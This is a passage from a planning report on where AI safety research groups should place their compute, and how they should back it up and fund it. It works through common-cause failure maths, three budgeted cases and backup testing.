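| Outside the US (rented) | Medium: some foreign hosts are American companies with shares in developers | Medium: US officials can't seize the machines, but export rules follow the chips | High: foreigners may lose closed models before Americans do | High: rents abroad can rise just as they do in the US |

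Several of these ratings depend on details. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists maintaining global AI leadership among the aims of American public compute, and safety research fits that aim only loosely. Owned chips rate "medium" on market shocks because hardware prices have risen along with rents. The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of one Nvidia workstation GPU rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 by August 2026, and that memory will probably stay scarce through 2027.

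A group should compare placements by the worst rating among the things its project can't do without. Adding up each row would be a mistake, because a low risk in one column doesn't make up for a high risk in another that can stop the work. With one point for low, two for medium and three for high, working inside a developer and owning chips would both score seven. But an evaluator that has to test an unreleased model can't do so on its own chips, and a group that wants to publish without a developer's permission shouldn't work inside one.

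### Why two placements can fail together

Using two placements, so that one survives if the other fails, protects less than it seems to because a single event can stop both.

In May 2024 UniSuper (2024), an Australian pension fund, reported that it had duplicated its systems in two places but lost both copies when Google Cloud deleted one subscription. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) later explained that the copies were in two zones of the same region. Google's staff had left a setting blank a year earlier, which gave the subscription a one-year term, and the system deleted it without warning when the term ended. Recovery took several days. Backups outside the subscription survived, including some in the same region. The second copy was lost because it belonged to the same subscription, so moving it further away wouldn't necessarily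 have saved it.

Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several failed together. Finding coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same hardware, software, staff, procedures or location. Two research clusters can also share a login, a government or a funder.

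The beta-factor method puts a number on this. Beta is the fraction of an item's failures that come from a shared cause:

β = rate of shared-cause failures / rate of all failures

If p is the yearly chance of losing each placement, the chance of losing both in the same year is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two placements has a 10% chance of loss, and half of that comes from a shared cause. The chance of losing both is 0.05 from the shared cause plus 0.05² from separate failures, or about 5%. If the placements were independent, it would be 0.1², or 1%.

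| Share of losses with a common cause (β) | Chance of losing both in a year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |

These inputs are illustrative because nobody has kept records of how often research groups lose their compute. A beta of 50% would be very high for an industrial safety system. According to Rausand, the checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 10%. But engineers deliberately separate such systems, whereas an AI safety group often pays two hosts from one grant and has the same engineer look after both.

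Adding a third placement with the same weakness would cut the yearly chance of losing everything only from 5.25% to 5.01%, because the shared event would stop all three. Removing the shared cause from the two original placements would cut it to 0.25%, because each would then have only its own 5% chance of loss. The table gives 1% for a beta of zero because the formula holds each placement's total risk at 10%. Rausand criticises the method for this, since lowering beta in the formula raises the rate of independent failures.

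The method also assumes that a shared event stops everything it can reach, but real events often stop only some of it. The June 2026 export order cut off Claude Fable 5 in Texas and London but left every group's chips running. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lets one component belong to several groups, each with its own shared cause. This describes research compute better, because a cluster in Zurich might share a funder with one in Texas but not a landlord.

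Two unrelated failures in the same year may not overlap. If each lasted a month and could start at any time, they would overlap about one time in six. A shared event stops both placements at once, so the yearly percentages understate how bad it is.

A group that uses two American developers could still lose access to both because of the US government. In June 2026, a group that lost Fable and tried to move to OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 could have been unable to get access to that either. Older models from both companies would have been a safer fallback.

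### Three cases and four failures

The following cases show how a group might combine placements. Each has a main placement, a backup and a body that controls the research. Each faces the same four failures: a developer ends access, a government bars foreign nationals from the newest closed models, rental prices double, and the main funder withdraws.

The cost estimates use $3 per GPU-hour for an H100 and $200,000 a year for each employee. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November. The H200 had risen by almost 15% in a week to $6.88, so a group that needs more memory per chip can expect to pay more than twice as much.

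### A ten-person group studying open-weight models

This group should rent. It can't spare an engineer to look after hardware, and the chips it needs may change when the next large open-weight model comes out. If it reserves 32 H100s for a year for about $840,000 and spends $2 million on staff, its budget is about $2.84 million.

The group should put 24 of the chips with its main host and eight with a second host in another country that has no American parent company. Researchers would use both clusters every day, so the eight backup chips would do work the group needed anyway. The extra cost of the backup comes from storing a second copy of the data and keeping the software working in both places. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, 100 terabytes would cost $24,000 a year. A month of an engineer's time adds about $17,000. The total of $41,000 is about 5% of the compute bill. However,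 no single job could use all 32 chips.

The group's research lead can choose small experiments, and three outside reviewers can rank the large ones. The funder should have no say over publication.

| Failure | What stops | For how long | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer ends access | Coding and labelling with its models | A few days, while staff switch to another model | All 32 chips and the experiments on them |
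| A government bars foreign nationals | The newest closed models, for some or all staff | 18 days in June 2026, perhaps longer next time | All 32 chips, downloaded models and older closed models |
| Rental prices double | Nothing until renewal, then half the computing | Until prices fall or the grant grows | 16 chips on the same budget |
| The main funder withdraws | Nothing at first, then most of the group's work | From about eight and a half months after the withdrawal until new money arrives | Three staff and eight chips |

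The last row assumes that the main funder pays 70% of the budget and that the group has six months' spending, or $1.42 million, in reserve. The shortfall would be about $166,000 a month, which the reserve could cover for eight and a half months. After that, the other funders' $850,000 a year would pay for three people and eight chips.

The second host helps very little in any of these four failures. Higher rents and the loss of the funder would affect both hosts, and the other two failures wouldn't affect the chips. The second host is there in case the main one suspends the group, goes bankrupt or loses its building. That protection is worth $41,000 a year, but the group shouldn't spend much more on a second host until it has a cash reserve and a second funder.

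It can make the hosts slightly less alike by having one contract end in January and the other in July. A price spike that lasted a few months would then affect only one renewal.

### An evaluator that tests unreleased models

An evaluator of unreleased closed models has to work inside a developer, no matter what hardware it owns. Suppose an evaluator has 20 employees and embeds six of them at one developer, on terms like those METR got from Anthropic.

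Its backup should be a second team of three people at another developer, with 16 rented H100s for building and checking tests on open-weight models. The three extra salaries would cost $600,000 a year and the chips about $420,000. The total, roughly $1 million, would be a fifth of the evaluator's $5 million budget.

Even at that price, it would protect the evaluator better than it would protect any particular study. If access ended halfway through a study, the second team could test the same methods on a different model, but only the first developer could finish the original work, because no other company can supply its unreleased model. The evaluator should therefore publish interim results and negotiate the right to finish its report after access ends, using evidence it has already collected.

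The controlling body should be a board that excludes developers' employees and shareholders. It should decide which developers to evaluate and when a report is ready, and it should publish any refusal of access.

| Failure | What stops | For how long | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer ends access | The study of its unreleased models | Probably for good | The second team, the tests and any models on general sale |
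| A government bars foreign nationals | Foreign employees' work at both developers | Two weeks in June 2026 for staff with an exemption | Work by US citizens and permanent residents, and tests on open-weight models |
| Rental prices double | Half of the evaluator's own computing, at renewal | Until prices fall or the budget grows | Both embedded teams, on the developers' chips |
| The main funder withdraws | Nothing at first, then most of the staff's work | From at least a year after the withdrawal, with a 12-month reserve | The tests, published reports and whatever other donors fund |

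If the first developer ended access, the six staff might wait months for another placement. Delays like this can happen even when a developer is willing. Transluce's pilot didn't start until more than two months after OpenAI had promised outsiders access.

A foreign evaluator could also wait longer than the two weeks in the table, since American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. An evaluator in London would have had no date for regaining access. A foreign evaluator can limit the disruption by training at least two people to run each important test, so that the test can continue if one of them loses access.

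The evaluator needs a bigger reserve than the open-weight group because it can't replace a lost grant with a developer's money without giving up its independence. Having several funders also helps. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced such an arrangement for a safety research nonprofit. But a crash in AI shares could make many donors cut their grants in the same year.

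### A funder with $100 million over three years

A funder of this size can support many groups and buy a cluster for them to share, but it can't compete with developers on scale. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that developers have far more compute, since 512 H100s would be about 0.04% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The funder should concentrate on research that developers can't or won't do, and on work that others can repeat.

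| Use | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Grants for salaries and other research costs | $45.0 million |
| Main placement: 384 owned H100s | $19.5 million |
| Backup: 128 H100s reserved abroad | $10.1 million |
| Paid use of closed and hosted open-weight models | $8.0 million |
| Allocation body and security reviews | $2.4 million |
| Cash reserve | $15.0 million |

Owning is cheaper here because the funder knows it will need the chips for three years and has enough of them to spread an engineer's salary across. At $35,000 each, 384 chips would cost $13.4 million to buy. Running them for three years at $0.60 per chip-hour would add $6.1 million, for a total of $19.5 million. Reserving the same number would cost $30.3 million. Owning would still cost less at $2.75 for each hour used, which is in the middle of IntuitionLabs' range, since three years at 85% use would come to about $24 million.

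A separate nonprofit should own the machines and keep them in a rented building near the staff who look after them. It should reserve the other 128 chips in Canada, Switzerland, Britain or the EU, from a host with no American parent company. This backup takes 10% of the budget, but researchers would use it for ordinary projects, so most of that money also buys research. An independent allocation body should choose the projects for both clusters, and the funder should have no vote.

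| Failure | What stops | For how long | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer ends access | Grantees' work with its models | A few days for most, permanently for studies of those models | All 512 chips, of which 64 could run Kimi K3 |
| A government bars foreign nationals | The newest closed models, for foreign grantees or for everyone | Probably weeks | All 512 chips and downloaded models |
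| Rental prices double | Nothing on either cluster | No interruption until the reservation ends | All 512 chips, with the owned ones worth more |
| The funder withdraws after a year | Most salaries | From about three months after the withdrawal until other donors step in | The owned chips, with money to run them for two more years |

A stricter order could bar foreigners from using advanced chips on American soil as well as from using models. Foreign grantees would then have to share the 128 chips abroad, a quarter of the total. The allocation body should decide in advance which projects would move there, because it would have little time to hold a new competition after such an order.

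The funder's own withdrawal would do the most damage. By the end of the first year, the nonprofit would own its chips but still owe $6.7 million for the reservation abroad, and running its own machines for two more years would cost $4 million. Paying both would leave $4.3 million of the reserve, enough for a little over three months of research grants, after which the clusters would have very few researchers to use them.

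If the contract let the nonprofit transfer the reservation, the reserve could cover almost nine months of grants. Either way, the money has to belong to the nonprofit already, so the funder should hand over the full $15 million when it buys the chips and give up any right to take the money back.

### Turning a backup into something usable

All three cases assume that the group can move its work. A contract with a second host isn't enough if the only copy of the data is at the first host, or if only one engineer knows how to start the experiments.

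The group needs to store the second copy of its code, data, model weights and checkpoints with a different company, under a separate login and payment method. UniSuper's surviving backups show why this separation matters. The copy should include the exact software versions and settings for each experiment, because a model may give different results after a software update. Someone at the group, not the host, should hold the passwords and encryption keys.

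To check that the backup works, someone other than the usual engineer should try every three months to repeat a known result at the second host without using anything from the main one. Renting eight H100s for a day would cost less than $600. The group should record how many hours it takes to get the first correct result and fix whatever caused the delay.

The test should cover AI tools as well as chips. Greenberg Traurig warned after the June order that a company may indirectly give foreign colleagues access to a controlled model, for example through a shared automated agent. A group with international staff should know how to disable one model in every shared tool within a day.

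A second contract should reserve some chips, because an account with no reservation may be useless in a shortage. Waiting also tends to cost more. In mid-October, EconoTimes found a median advertised price of $3.53 for an H100-hour, 29% above the price in actual transactions. A group that has to find chips in a day will probably pay closer to the advertised price. The group should agree with the second host now on how quickly it can add chips and what they will cost.

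The cash reserve covers expenses between a failure and a permanent solution. Candid's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?* gives three to six months of expenses as a common goal, with one full payroll as the minimum and two years' budget as the maximum. Georgetown University's *Using Operating Reserves During a Crisis* describes nonprofits with less than three months of reserves as financially weakened. Safety groups should aim for at least six months, since most depend on a few large grants that may take longer than that to replace.

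Candid also recommends a written policy on when the organisation can spend the reserve and who can authorise it. For a safety group, the policy should let the director spend a fixed amount on emergency compute without waiting for a board meeting. The board should decide beforehand when to start reducing staff or chips if rents stay high or no new funder appears, because a group that waits until the reserve is empty cannot pay for an orderly move.
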